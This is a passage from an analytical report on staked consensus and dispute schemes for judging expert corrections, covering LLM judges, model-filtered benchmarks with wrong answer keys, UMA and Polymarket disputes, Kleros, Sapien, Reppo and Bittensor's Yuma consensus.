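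The proposed gatekeeper is a leading language model that accepts or rejects each piece of evidence and gives its reasons. For a limited time afterwards, anyone may bid a stake for the right to dispute the decision, and the highest bidder wins. The winner writes a counter-argument, and the same model decides again, given the whole exchange. If the verdict changes, the challenger recovers the stake and earns a small reward. Otherwise the platform slashes the stake and keeps the money.

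Hossain and colleagues claim that a trader who knows the model has made a mistake can expect to profit from a dispute, but this is true only if the model is likely to reverse its verdict. A trader might also have a bet that gains from the reversal, but a contributor usually has only the reward. With a $40 stake and a $5 reward, a challenge is profitable on average only if the chance of a reversal exceeds 89 percent. The conservator may be 90 percent sure that her correction is right, but if she thinks the model has a 60 percent chance of reversing its verdict, her expected loss from disputing is $13. She is again betting on the judge's opinion, although here she can argue her case.

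The dispute could help if the model made its first decision carelessly or lacked a fact the expert can supply. It is much less likely to help if the model has learned the same wrong rule as the field, because the same model makes both decisions. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the judge "remains a centralized point of failure" and expect better models to make such errors rarer. An operator could reduce the problem by sending disputes to a person or an unrelated model, and by not keeping the slashed stakes.

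A different score applies when an outside event will settle the bet. It measures how far new evidence moves the model's beliefs. Suppose the model gives epoxy a probability of 0.9 and animal glue and white glue 0.05 each. The conservator's explanation moves epoxy to 0.3 and animal glue to 0.65. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between two sets of probabilities, gives her evidence 1.34 units of credit. This score clearly improves on plain likelihood because it rewards her for changing the model's answer.

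But a fluent false argument that moved the model equally far towards white glue would earn the same 1.34 units. Since the measure is never negative, a second argument that returned the model to its original beliefs after the conservator's correction would earn another 0.86. Hossain and colleagues expect the model's knowledge of the world to make it discount false evidence. That is reasonable for most subjects, but a correction is valuable precisely where the model's knowledge is wrong. Their market limits the damage because the outside event still decides who wins the bet, but there is no such event when corrections lack ground truth.

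### An exam filtered by models

Models helped decide which expert answers to keep in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues, 2025), the organisers chose five models and kept only questions that all five failed. They also had people review the material, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the collection, credits dozens of auditors.

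Cheng and colleagues object that the filter makes comparisons unfair. If two models are equally good and a tester keeps only the questions that one solved and the other failed, the first will look far better. Likewise, a new model will look better than the five used to choose the questions, even if it is no more capable.

The filter could also collect wrong answer keys. A model fails a question when its answer differs from the key, which may happen because the question is hard or because the key is wrong. A model can pass a question with a wrong key only by making the same mistake as its author. Suppose 5 percent of submitted questions have wrong keys, and all five models fail 98 percent of those. The share of wrong keys among the questions that remain then depends on how often the models fail the others:

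| Questions with correct keys that all five models fail | Wrong keys among the questions kept |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 34% |

The filter does little harm when the models fail nearly every question, but it does more harm as they improve. Once they can answer most of the sound questions, a large share of those left are there because the question writer made a mistake.

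Later audits did find many wrong keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of the physics questions, and 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible, so a flawless physicist would have scored about 84 percent on those 99. The researchers also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. One question, about metal fatigue, assumed a limit of ten million cycles, although one million is equally standard.

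*HLE-Verified* (2026) sorted the faults it found by type. Incorrect answers made up 97 percent of the answer faults in biology and medicine and 71 percent in chemistry. These are shares of the faults, so they don't measure how many questions were wrong. One medical question described a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and its listed answer placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. The right answer was the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nuclei. Any model that answered "midbrain" would have been marked wrong, which would have helped to keep the question in the exam.

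The audits are consistent with the filter favouring wrong keys, but they can't establish that it did. If 5 percent of submitted physics questions had wrong keys, a filter whose models all failed about 27 percent of the sound questions would produce the 16 percent that the audit found. A filter with no effect would produce the same figure if 16 percent of the submitted keys were wrong. To tell these explanations apart, someone would also have to audit the questions that the filter rejected.

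*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used a similar filter for the opposite purpose. It flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly, then checked the flagged questions by hand against the original exams. The check found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 such questions. Most of the other flagged questions were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question. Being flagged was therefore a useful reason to check a question's key, but poor evidence by itself that the key was wrong or that the question was difficult.

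Hossain and colleagues' market would avoid part of the problem, because a question that every model fails earns no credit. But that rule would also discard the hardest valid questions. Top credit goes to a question that exactly one model answers correctly, and that question could have a wrong answer key that one model matched by happening to make the same mistake.

### Improving results on the panel's own test

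An error in the answer key does more damage when the operator uses test results to judge corrections. Suppose a panel labels 100 test questions about old instruments, and ten of the labels follow an outdated rule that the model also follows. A conservator submits a correction that teaches the correct rule, the operator trains the model on it, and the model changes its answers to those ten questions. Its score falls by ten points, so the operator slashes the conservator's stake. A training example that correctly placed the eye palsy in the midbrain could lower a model's score on Humanity's Last Exam for the same reason.

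Keeping the test secret doesn't solve this. Cheng and colleagues propose PeerBench, a system of secret tests meant to complement public ones. Its validators face slashing and publish hashes of the questions and answers in advance. The hashes can prove that nobody changed an answer later, but not that the answer was correct. The test is independent evidence only if its labels come from another source, such as laboratory results or repairs whose outcome is already known.

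A model's disagreement with an expert is still evidence that the expert may be wrong, and it becomes stronger evidence as models improve. Suppose an expert is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions, her errors are independent of the model's, and she submits a correction whenever they disagree. If the model is right 60 percent of the time, 86 percent of her corrections are right. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, only half are, and at 95 percent only 32 percent are. A real expert won't submit every disagreement, and in her own specialty she may be much more accurate than the model. But an operator would train the model on many human mistakes by ignoring its judgment, and would lose the most needed corrections by letting it decide. The operator can use a disagreement as *Beyond Accuracy* did, to choose what a trusted person should check, and leave the stake alone until that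 person has checked it.

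## Field evidence: staked votes on disputed facts

UMA and Kleros are among the longest-running examples of agreement scoring with real deposits. Both slash people who vote against the majority, without waiting for a trusted person to check the verdict. The votes are on questions that no program can answer, such as whether a government agreed to a deal or a freelancer finished a job.

These votes are only partly comparable to expert corrections, because the voters judge events and contract wording, mostly from public evidence. A voter can look up whether two governments signed a treaty, but not whether an old repair has stopped a soundboard from moving. If staked majorities misjudge public facts, they will probably do no better on facts that only a few specialists know, but success on public facts wouldn't show that they can judge specialist ones. The field cases are harsher in one respect,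 because people can bet on an outcome and then vote on it. A wrong verdict may earn them far more than they could lose in stake, which would rarely be true of a correction with a $10 reward.

### From a proposal to a vote

UMA's best-known customer is Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When the event is over, someone has to report the outcome to the program that holds the money. UMA's "optimistic oracle" accepts a report unless somebody objects.

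The reporter, called a proposer, posts a bond, typically $750 (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Oracle Is Not Enough*). Anyone can challenge the answer by posting an equal bond. The challenge window lasts two hours to two days (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). On Polymarket, a first challenge can reset the question and invite a new proposal (Nechepurenko, 2026, *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*). A later challenge can send the question to UMA's token holders, who vote under commit-reveal, with votes weighted by stake. The vote takes 48 to 96 hours, and an answer needs 65 percent to pass.

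UMA then slashes the voters on the losing side. It also penalises missed votes. Liu and colleagues call these penalties proportional, but neither they nor Kota give a percentage. The rate determines how much research is worth to a voter. At a hypothetical 0.1 percent, someone with $1,000 staked would risk $1 per vote, less than the $4 at which Liu and colleagues price 20 minutes of checking.

In UMA's system, the winning vote defines the correct outcome, so the system has no independent way to discover that a majority was wrong, and a corrupt majority keeps its stake. The intended deterrent to corruption is that UMA's token would lose value if people stopped trusting the votes.

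### How often people object

Kota puts the share of proposals that anyone disputes at about 1.5 percent. Nechepurenko reconstructed Polymarket's history from blockchain records and counted 1,604 disputes across 159,447 proposals, or 1 percent. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found disputes in 1,634 of 529,408 markets, or 0.31 percent.

The last two studies count almost the same number of disputes, so nearly all of the difference in their dispute rates comes from how many markets each one includes. Polymarket has added huge numbers of short, repetitive markets, such as bets on a cryptocurrency's price over 15 minutes, and nearly three-quarters of the markets in Mahrous and Di Pietro's full sample date from 2026. A price feed can settle such bets, so adding them lowers the dispute rate without improving any verdicts. The disputed markets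 also carried 8.6 percent of the trading volume, which makes the average disputed market about 28 times the size of the average market.

A platform can have a low dispute rate and still accept many errors. For example, two platforms might each have 1,000 proposals. On the first, 10 proposals are wrong, and people challenge all of them along with 5 that are right. On the second, 100 are wrong, and people challenge only 15 of them. Both have a dispute rate of 1.5 percent, but the second lets 85 wrong proposals stand.

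People may let errors stand because objecting is expensive. A trader who would gain $300 from a reversal and must risk a $750 bond needs a 71 percent chance of winning to break even. If she also collected half of the proposer's bond, she would still need 53 percent. Half of the markets in Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample attracted less than $3,542 in trades over their lifetime, so many traders will have less than $300 to gain.

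Many of the disputes that do reach a vote are easy. Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 of UMA's voting records from before June 2026. In 54 percent of them, the voters decided only that the proposer had answered too early. They chose yes or no in 44 percent and "unknown" in 2 percent.

Harder questions draw more disputes. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's data, each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23 percent higher odds of a dispute. Markets with no identifiable source for the answer had about five times the odds of a dispute compared with markets that relied on an automatic feed. Other differences between the markets may explain these associations. Few corrections in a niche field have a source that everyone accepts, so an operator will probably see a higher dispute rate than a market on Bitcoin prices would.

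### Who holds the votes

A small number of wallets can decide a UMA vote. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) report in *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* that the top five wallets control 45.6 percent of votes and the top 13 control more than 65 percent. They date these figures only to "the time of writing", and the survey has been revised since it was first posted in October 2025. Ownership could be more concentrated than the wallet figures suggest, because one person can hold several wallets, or less concentrated, because one wallet can hold tokens for several people.

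A block of votes also changes the odds for everyone else. The table assumes that the block's share is a share of the votes cast:

| Block voting together | Support it needs from the other votes | Support its opponents need from the other votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% |
| 25% | 53% | 87% |
| 45.6% (the five largest wallets) | 36% | Not possible |

The owners of the five largest wallets could therefore block any answer, and they could pass one with about a third of the remaining votes. A small voter who wants to avoid a penalty has good reason to find out what those owners think.

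### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025, UMA's voters settled a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Traders had exchanged about $7 million. Someone proposed "yes" although the two countries had not yet reached a qualifying agreement. Someone else challenged the proposal, but the voters accepted "yes" as the answer. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026), which proposes a rival system, says one actor with about 25 percent of the voting power changed the outcome. Liu and colleagues cite a news headline in which Polymarket calls the incident an "unprecedented" governance attack.

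Liu and colleagues say public evidence showed the market wasn't yet ready to settle, and they treat the verdict as a security failure. The market's wording left a little room for argument, since a government can agree in principle before it signs anything, but the verdict looks much more like capture than a real difference of interpretation.

The actor cast 25 percent of the votes, though, so it still needed more than half of the others. Some of those voters may have read the question the same way, while others may have voted "yes" to protect their stakes because they expected it to win. The vote totals don't show how many did each. Rahman and colleagues suggest that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when a large holder visibly backs a wrong answer. Commit-reveal should hide the holder's vote, but it can't stop the holder from announcing it. A famous conservator could influence a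 panel in the same way without owning any tokens.

Such an attack can be very profitable. Once the true outcome is clear, shares in the losing answer trade for almost nothing. Someone who bought 100,000 of them at 5 cents each would turn $5,000 into $100,000 if the vote went the wrong way. Liu and colleagues therefore require the stake behind a vote to be at least

(possible gain from a wrong verdict) / 0.65,

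so that the 65 percent an attacker must control is worth as much as the prize. A possible gain of $6.5 million would call for $10 million in stake. They compared past disputes with the stakes that UMA's voters held at the time, using the value of the outstanding bets as the possible gain. After obtaining usable figures for 3,029 markets, they found 24 for which all the voters' stakes together were too small.

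Even a large stake deters attackers only if they can lose it. Liu and colleagues add a trusted reviewer, who can find that a majority voted wrongly and slash its stake after the market has paid out. Their simulation suggests that attracting enough stake would be cheap. If checking an outcome costs a voter $1 on average, a reward of about $120 or less is enough for 99 percent of the markets that can be secured, partly because a few large holders can often supply all the stake. This is a sensible way to make bribery expensive, but it adds no knowledge about the disputed fact, because a vote backed by $10 million may rest on one person's reading of the evidence.

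### The Zelensky suit

The other famous dispute was over the meaning of "suit". Polymarket asked whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025, and people traded more than $200 million on the question. He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. People proposed both answers, others disputed both, and in July UMA's voters settled on "no".

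Even descriptions of the outfit differ. Rahman and colleagues mention matching trousers, while *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that some traders rejected it as a suit because it lacked a matching set or a tie. Rahman and colleagues classify the case under "borderline categories" and note that the media equivocated too.

Traders who had bet on "yes" complained that a few large holders controlled the vote. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied any manipulation, but Schuh lists the case as oracle manipulation. The concentration of tokens makes the complaint plausible, but the verdict is poor evidence for it, since independent tailors might also have disagreed. In the mineral case, an observer could compare the vote with what had happened, whereas here people still disagreed after everyone could see the clothes.

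A voter who sincerely considered the outfit a suit was still on the losing side. A conservator who wanted to leave an instrument's old wood alone would likewise be outvoted on a panel that wanted the instrument made playable.

### When the question is the problem

Other markets have had similar problems. The organisers of the 2024 World Blitz Championship declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) points out that the market could mark only one outcome as true. In 2026 traders sued Polymarket over a market on whether the company Strategy would sell Bitcoin before a deadline. Strategy had sold before the deadline but announced the sale after it.

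Rahman and colleagues also list markets with no ground truth. One was on whether an American strike had destroyed an Iranian nuclear facility. The two governments gave different accounts, and no neutral party could visit the site. Rahman and colleagues advise avoiding such questions or offering "unverified" as an answer. A scheme for expert corrections can't avoid questions without ground truth, because they are the reason for having the scheme. But it could easily offer "unverified" as an answer, and pay validators for saying that the evidence doesn't settle a question.

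Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous markets from their security guarantee. They write that slashing voters for departing from the right answer is "not well-defined" if there is no unique right answer. They would address ambiguity before the vote, through clearer wording, named sources and prompt clarifications.

Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official clarifications by the creators of Polymarket markets. Of those he could link to a particular request for an answer, 83 percent came after the request was created but before the first proposal. A clarification can settle an argument cheaply, but it can also change the terms of a bet after people have made it. Rahman and colleagues note that traders who miss the notice are at a disadvantage. Polymarket can reduce this risk by announcing notices in advance, publishing them at a fixed hour and clearing standing orders beforehand.

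UMA has also changed its rules, and a newer version of its oracle lets an operator restrict who may propose an answer. Nechepurenko cautions that the documentation doesn't show how consistently anyone enforced this in the past. The restriction should reduce premature proposals, which account for over half of the recorded votes, but it doesn't change how concentrated voting power is. Both changes give people other than the voters more say in the decision. The creator of a market, like the author of a rubric, may decide a contested point before anyone votes on it.

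### Language models as arbiters

Most of these questions require reading the rules and searching the news, which language models can also do. Wen and colleagues collected 558 disputed Polymarket events in October 2025 and used the 259 that had reached a final ruling. They asked five models to search the web and settle each event, ran each model three times, and took its majority answer.

| Model | Agreement with the final ruling | Same answer in all three runs |
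|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen Max | 89% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71% | 86% |

The middle column shows how often each model agreed with UMA, which Wen and colleagues treat as the ground truth. A model that correctly found no mineral deal would therefore have been marked wrong, and sharing UMA's mistakes would have raised a model's score. The researchers told the models to use only information from before each ruling, but a web search could still have turned up a later report of the result.

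The rulings may not all have come from votes either. Wen and colleagues give a typical history as "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved". This history has only one dispute, and on Polymarket a first dispute can reset the question without a vote. In some of the 259 cases, the models may therefore have matched a second proposal that nobody challenged.

They also asked four models to predict disputes from a market's rules alone. On a balanced set of 1,098 events, the best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They conclude that wording is not decisive. Mahrous and Di Pietro did find a link between wording and disputes in a much larger sample, but their scores are also too imprecise to predict which individual markets will be disputed. An operator could use such a link to decide which kinds of correction need closer review, but not to predict which individual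 corrections will be disputed.

Kota used a more independent reference, testing three models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated prediction market whose own staff decide the outcomes. All three models read the same search results. The best single model was right 82.4 percent of the time, and combining the three models' answers by confidence raised this only to 83.4 percent, because they tended to make the same errors. When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76 percent, worse than any of them alone. Kota attributes the fall to confident models talking others out of correct answers, which somewhat supports keeping votes sealed.

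Agreement between the models was still useful. When all three gave the same answer with high confidence, which happened on 47 percent of the questions, they were right 97.9 percent of the time. On the rest, the combined accuracy works out at only about 71 percent, so Kota would send those to people. Most of the questions, though, covered ordinary subjects such as politics, sport and entertainment. Accuracy was above 92 percent for sport and below 67 percent for cryptocurrency and company news. The models in both studies are also weaker than those available now. Better models will probably settle more public facts correctly, but a web search won't reveal what a conservator learned by examining one instrument.

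### Kleros and its appeals

Kleros draws a few jurors for each case, with odds proportional to stake, rather than asking all its token holders to vote. Jurors who vote with the majority, whom Kleros calls coherent, receive the fees and the stakes of those who don't. In a worked example from Schuh's design, which copies these economics, two coherent jurors each earn a $7 fee and share the 200 units of collateral that the third juror loses. If a unit is worth a dollar, the third juror loses nearly 30 times the fee.

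According to *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023), people have used Kleros for disputes over escrow payments, insurance and which tokens belong on a list, and the jurors may be untrained volunteers. Schuh writes that Kleros has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) already gave that figure, qualified by "allegedly", so the figure is probably out of date.

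Each appeal doubles the panel and adds one juror, so 3 jurors become 7, then 15, then 31. This makes bribery more expensive, but a larger panel improves the verdict only when each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. An appeal therefore wouldn't help the conservator with an unfamiliar claim.

Schuh's design lets the creator of a court admit only jurors with a credential, such as one from a professional society. That could make the jurors much more accurate on a subject the profession understands, although Schuh concedes that no mechanism creates competence.

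### Coherence and accuracy

Kleros relies on the truth being its jurors' Schelling point. Schwartzbach (2020) wrote in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* that nobody had studied Kleros's error rate, so whether its jurors converge on the truth "remains conjecture". No such study seems to have appeared since.

A high rate of coherence doesn't show that the jurors' verdicts are correct. If three jurors judge independently and are each right 90 percent of the time, an average of 91 percent of their votes are coherent, and their majority is right 97 percent of the time. If all three instead copy a chatbot that is right 60 percent of the time, all their votes are coherent, but their majority is right only 60 percent of the time. In the mineral dispute, if Liu and colleagues are right about the facts, the coherent voters were wrong.

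Measuring accuracy would require trusted checks on a random sample of closed cases, including proposals that nobody challenged. Results for premature proposals should be reported separately, because combining them with results for easy cases would obscure failures on the hard ones.

Schwartzbach's own analysis shows why the missing number matters. He considers a buyer and a seller who leave a payment x with a program until the goods arrive. If they disagree about whether the goods arrived, each can wager an amount w on winning before an arbiter, who errs with probability e. The winner recovers the wager and takes the payment. An honest seller will defend herself only if x(1 − e) exceeds we, and a dishonest one will give up only if w(1 − e) exceeds xe. Both conditions hold when

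xe/(1 − e) < w < x(1 − e)/e.

For a $100 payment and an arbiter who errs 30 percent of the time, any wager between $43 and $233 works. At a 45 percent error rate, the range narrows to between $82 and $122, and at 50 percent no wager works. A $150 wager would therefore protect an honest seller if the error rate is 30 percent, but scare her into giving up if it is 45 percent. An operator who knows only how often the jurors agree can't tell which of these error rates they have.

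## Field evidence: staked scoring of AI work

People settle facts and contracts on UMA and Kleros, while on Sapien they judge whether a piece of work for AI is good enough, which is much closer to judging an expert's correction. Sapien required stakes at first but has since made them optional.

### Sapien's staking rules

Under Sapien's staking rules, a contributor locks some of the company's tokens before starting a complex task, and someone with a higher reputation reviews the result. Masters review experts, experts review contributors, and contributors review trainees. Critical tasks may need several reviewers. Approved work earns a reward, while the penalty for poor work depends on how serious and how frequent the fault is:

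| Fault | Penalty |
|---|---|
| An occasional poor task | A warning, retraining or temporary limits |
| Repeated poor work, or false validations | Up to 25% of the stake, lower reputation and requalification |
| Malice or fraud | Up to 100% of the stake and permanent removal |

These tiers punish an occasional wrong rejection less than a fixed slash for every rejection would, but they don't help someone whose reviewers keep making the same mistake. Suppose the conservator submits ten corrections, all of them right, and the senior reviewers accept only six. Her record then shows four failures, the same as that of a careless contributor who got four wrong. Both now have a history of "repeated issues" and can lose a quarter of their stakes. Sapien describes no appeal process, and nobody ranks above the masters to review their decisions.

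The rules also give an uncertain validator a reason to reject work. They penalise approving poor work but include no specific penalty for rejecting good work, although the term "false validations" could cover both.

The deposit shows that a contributor has tokens and will risk them, and the review shows that a senior person approved the work. Seniority depends on earlier approvals. In February 2026, Sapien's chief executive, Rowan Stone, explained that validators qualify in a specialty by first doing the work and having others validate it. If most of a field has learned the wrong rule, the people who follow that rule will therefore qualify most easily.

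Larger stakes also earn larger rewards. Someone who locks 2,500 tokens for a year gets 1.5 times the normal pay, the same multiplier that Sapien gives its top-performing fifth. On a $10 task, an average performer with that stake earns $15.00, while a top performer with 250 tokens locked for a month earns $15.06. A buyer who looked only at earnings could hardly tell whether they came from skill or from a large stake.

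### Optional stakes

Stone's February post argues strongly for staking. He says that when staked validators cast sealed votes and reach consensus, "that agreement is the quality signal". He dismisses reputation systems, which Sapien had tried, as "free to build and cheap to burn", because a cheat can build up a good score and then sacrifice it for one valuable fraud.

He was less sure how to combine the votes. Sapien was considering a cap on each validator's influence, but also a panel of the highest stakers, on the theory that validators stake more when they are more confident. They may equally stake more because they have more money. Stone wrote that only real use would show which design worked best for which task.

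In May 2026 Sapien announced that buyers could choose how much assurance a project needs, with "collateral applied where it adds value rather than on every job". Buyers now write the rubric, and the company has moved from basic weekly tasks to skilled work in fields such as security, robotics and medical imaging.

By mid-June, stakes were no longer the default. Sapien's *How consensus works* describes an "Identity mode" in which named, vetted validators risk no money. Many of them first judge reference items that experts have already scored. They are paid for each completed review, and their reputation grows when their judgments are close to the final consensus. The conservator who notices what others miss would keep her money in this mode but lose standing, as she would in Huang and colleagues' scheme.

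Validators score each question on the rubric separately, and a question is settled when enough of the weighted votes cluster, with a suggested threshold of 70 percent. If a required question falls short, more senior validators join, and their votes count for more. Suppose five junior validators split three to two over a correction. The leading view has only 60 percent, so two senior validators join, each with three votes. If both side with the minority, the minority view now has eight of the eleven votes, or 73 percent, and wins.

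That uses scarce experts sensibly when the juniors are split. But if four of the five make the same mistake, they reach 80 percent agreement and the seniors never see the correction.

Projects can still require collateral. Sapien's *Consensus simulator* uses the weighted median of the votes as the group's verdict, and validators lose more collateral the further their scores are from that median. It also notes that most projects rely on vetting, rewards and reputation instead of collateral.

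Sapien hasn't tied the change to any measurement of accuracy, so the change is weak evidence that staking failed. Perhaps the company found that hospitals and radiologists don't want to handle tokens. The change suggests that Sapien expects buyers to pay for a panel's verdict even if no deposit backs it.

Some version of Sapien's system is evidently running, but the planned V1 launch remains unconfirmed. In February Sapien planned to release V1 in the second quarter of 2026, and in May it moved the target to the third quarter. In its June documentation, Sapien already described the system as live on the blockchain it uses and Identity mode as the default for v1. Its later announcements cover a new token vault, rewards for depositing tokens and a trial on car data, but they don't announce the V1 release by name.

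The new vault also makes total deposits a poor measure of how much money backs validators' judgements. Depositors can earn up to 20 percent a year, and they risk slashing only if they then lock their tokens behind a validator.

### Sapien's own trials

Sapien has published results from two small trials. In the first, validators without medical training judged skin lesions, and Sapien compared their consensus with a reference set. The consensus matched the reference set "a majority of the time" across 154 scored items, with a margin of error of 7.1 percentage points. Sapien didn't give the match rate, but if this is an ordinary 95 percent margin, the rate was about 72 percent.

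The base-rate trap applies here too, so that figure means little unless we know how many of the lesions were harmless. Sapien treated the run as a baseline and planned to repeat it with medical experts.

In the second trial, Sapien says its system found all nine errors among 250 labels in a set of car data, and that AI triage cut human review by 74 percent. This is encouraging, but nine errors are too few to establish a detection rate. A process that catches only 80 percent of errors would catch all nine about 13 percent of the time. The announcement doesn't mention stakes, so the result can't be credited to slashing.

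Sapien evaluates its system with something close to trusted checks. The lesion trial had a reference set, and the company now uses a few experts' answers to test AI judges before those judges review a larger collection. It has also offered a car or $25,000 to the first of five robotics and AI teams whose dataset defeats the system. The challenge's three-day clock starts only when expert reference judgements are ready. Agreement among the validators wouldn't be enough to win.

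### Reppo's narrower claim

Reppo, another token project, claims less about what a stake can do. Its *Stake-Assured Human Feedback* describes a scheme in which people lock tokens to get votes, which they use to support or oppose data submissions. Locking more tokens, or locking them for longer, gives more votes. The page doesn't describe any slashing. A voter's tokens stay locked for the chosen term whether she judges well or badly, so she mainly gives up the use of that money during the term.

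Reppo says that stake does not "create expertise where none exists", and it does not claim that concentrated capital automatically reveals the truth. Expertise has to come from the owner of each market, who sets the task and decides who may take part. This position is easier to defend than Stone's earlier claim that "the economics do the work" in Sapien's protocol, because it leaves the difficult question of who counts as an expert to a person.

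Even when only qualified people vote, those with more tokens have more influence. If ten conservators qualify and lock their tokens for the same length of time, one with 10,000 tokens can outvote nine with 1,000 each. Voting power also declines during each voting period, to reward early judgement. A conservator who spends half the period examining the instrument would therefore have less influence than if they had voted at once.

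Reppo claims that, with good task design and credible rules on who takes part, stake-backed competition can find useful signals faster than flat-rate annotation alone. It gives no measurements to support this, and finding signals faster wouldn't show that they are accurate.

### How Yuma consensus works

Bittensor has a much longer public record. Its validators score AI services, and a procedure called Yuma consensus turns the scores into payments. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) gives the formulas used before a redesign in February 2025.

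Suppose two services advise museums on repairs. One recommends epoxy for the harpsichord and the other recommends animal glue. Three validators each divide 100 points between them:

| Validator | Share of stake | Points for the epoxy service | Points for the animal-glue service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amanda | 40% | 80 | 20 |
| Ben | 35% | 80 | 20 |
| The conservator | 25% | 20 | 80 |

The program first finds a ceiling for each service, which is the highest score that validators holding at least half the stake gave or exceeded. This is roughly a stake-weighted median. The ceiling is 80 for the epoxy service, because Amanda and Ben hold 75 percent of the stake. It is 20 for the animal-glue service, because only the conservator scored it higher.

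Next, the program clips every score above the ceiling. The conservator's 80 points for animal glue become 20, while her low score for epoxy stays as it is. The program then adds up the clipped scores, weighted by stake:

Epoxy: 0.40 × 80 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65

Animal glue: 0.40 × 20 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.25 × 20 = 20

The epoxy service gets 65/85, or 76 percent, of the services' rewards, and the animal-glue service gets 24 percent. Without clipping, animal glue would have received 35 percent.

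The validators' own pay comes from a separate pool. Each validator has a claim on every service, which grows with her stake and with the score she gave it. The claim pays more if the service itself does well. Before calculating the claims, the program blends each validator's original scores with her clipped ones:

(1 − β) × original score + β × clipped score.

The setting β controls how heavily the program penalises scores above the ceiling. With the full penalty, β = 1, a validator's pay is proportional to her stake multiplied by the points she has left after clipping. The conservator keeps 40 of her 100 points, so she gets 11.8 percent of the validators' pool. She would have got 25 percent if she had copied Amanda's scores. Even with β = 0 she gets only 19 percent, because most of her claim is on a service that the others have marked down.

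The program also averages claims over time, so a single dissent reduces an expert's share only slightly. If the new round counts for a tenth of the average, and she had always agreed with the others before, her share falls from 25 to 23.7 percent. If she keeps dissenting, it drifts down towards 11.8 percent. As with the psychiatrists, the experts who lose most are those whose judgement consistently differs from the majority's.

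None of these steps tests what either glue does to a soundboard. If the conservator held 60 percent of the stake and everyone's scores stayed the same, the animal-glue service would receive 74 percent of the services' rewards, and Amanda and Ben would lose pay because their scores would be treated as wrong. Clipping can help prevent collusion by stopping a minority from inflating a favourite's score, but it works just as well against a minority that is right.

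### Lost earnings and lost stakes

Under the formulas that Lui and Sun give, Bittensor's penalty reduces a validator's earnings but never her deposit, though people sometimes call it slashing. If a round pays validators $100, the conservator earns $11.76 for dissenting instead of $25, and she keeps all her tokens. Slashing could leave her with less than she started with.

The difference matters most when people decide whether to join. Someone who expects to disagree with the majority can join Bittensor without risking her savings on each judgement, although her tokens may still lose value. Once she has joined, lost earnings push her towards the majority just as a slash would.

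The conservator's lost earnings can also reduce her influence. Holders who don't want to judge services can delegate their tokens to a validator and share that validator's earnings after commission. If the conservator earns less than half as much per token as Amanda, her delegators have a good reason to move their tokens. If they do, her opinion would carry even less weight in the next stake-weighted median, although no one was slashed.

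### Who held the stake and who earned the rewards

Lui and Sun collected more than 6.6 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025. The records cover 121,567 wallets in all 64 of Bittensor's subnets, which are separate markets for different kinds of AI work. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, under 1 percent of wallets together held a majority of it.

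Stake was somewhat less concentrated among validators than in these figures, because most of the wallets belonged to services, whose scores don't count in the median. Among validators alone, the richest 1 percent held 66 percent of the stake in the median subnet. That is still enough for them to set every ceiling if they score alike, so a handful of large holders could decide what counts as a correct judgement, as at UMA.

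Lui and Sun also measured how closely rewards followed stake and "performance". A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relationship:

| Relationship | Validators | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80–0.95 | 0.50–0.80 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10–0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45–0.65 | About 0 |

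They conclude that Bittensor rewards stake much more than quality. The claim that it rewards stake is well supported for validators, since the formula multiplies their claims by their stake. It is less clear for services, because a service's own stake doesn't appear in the formula for its reward. Successful services may leave their earnings staked, which would also produce a correlation between stake and reward.

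The second part is doubtful because "performance" doesn't measure quality. For validators, it measures how closely their scores match the median. For services, it is a trust score that also comes from the validators. In the example, the conservator performs badly with 25 percent of the stake and perfectly with 60 percent, although her opinion is the same. Large holders help set the median, so stake and performance would probably be correlated even if large holders judged no better than anyone else.

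Lui and Sun recalculated past rewards under several possible changes. The most powerful change ranked services partly by trust score. It could raise the correlation between performance and reward by up to 0.36, but at that point it almost eliminated the link between stake and reward. This would tie pay more closely to the validators' approval, which is an improvement only if their approval reflects quality.

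They also propose ignoring the part of any wallet's stake that exceeds the 88th percentile. When they applied this cap to past records, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1 or 2 percent to about 20 percent. But the large holders in those records had no cap to react to. If the cap were in force, a large holder could split her tokens among many wallets, each below it.

### Copying the median

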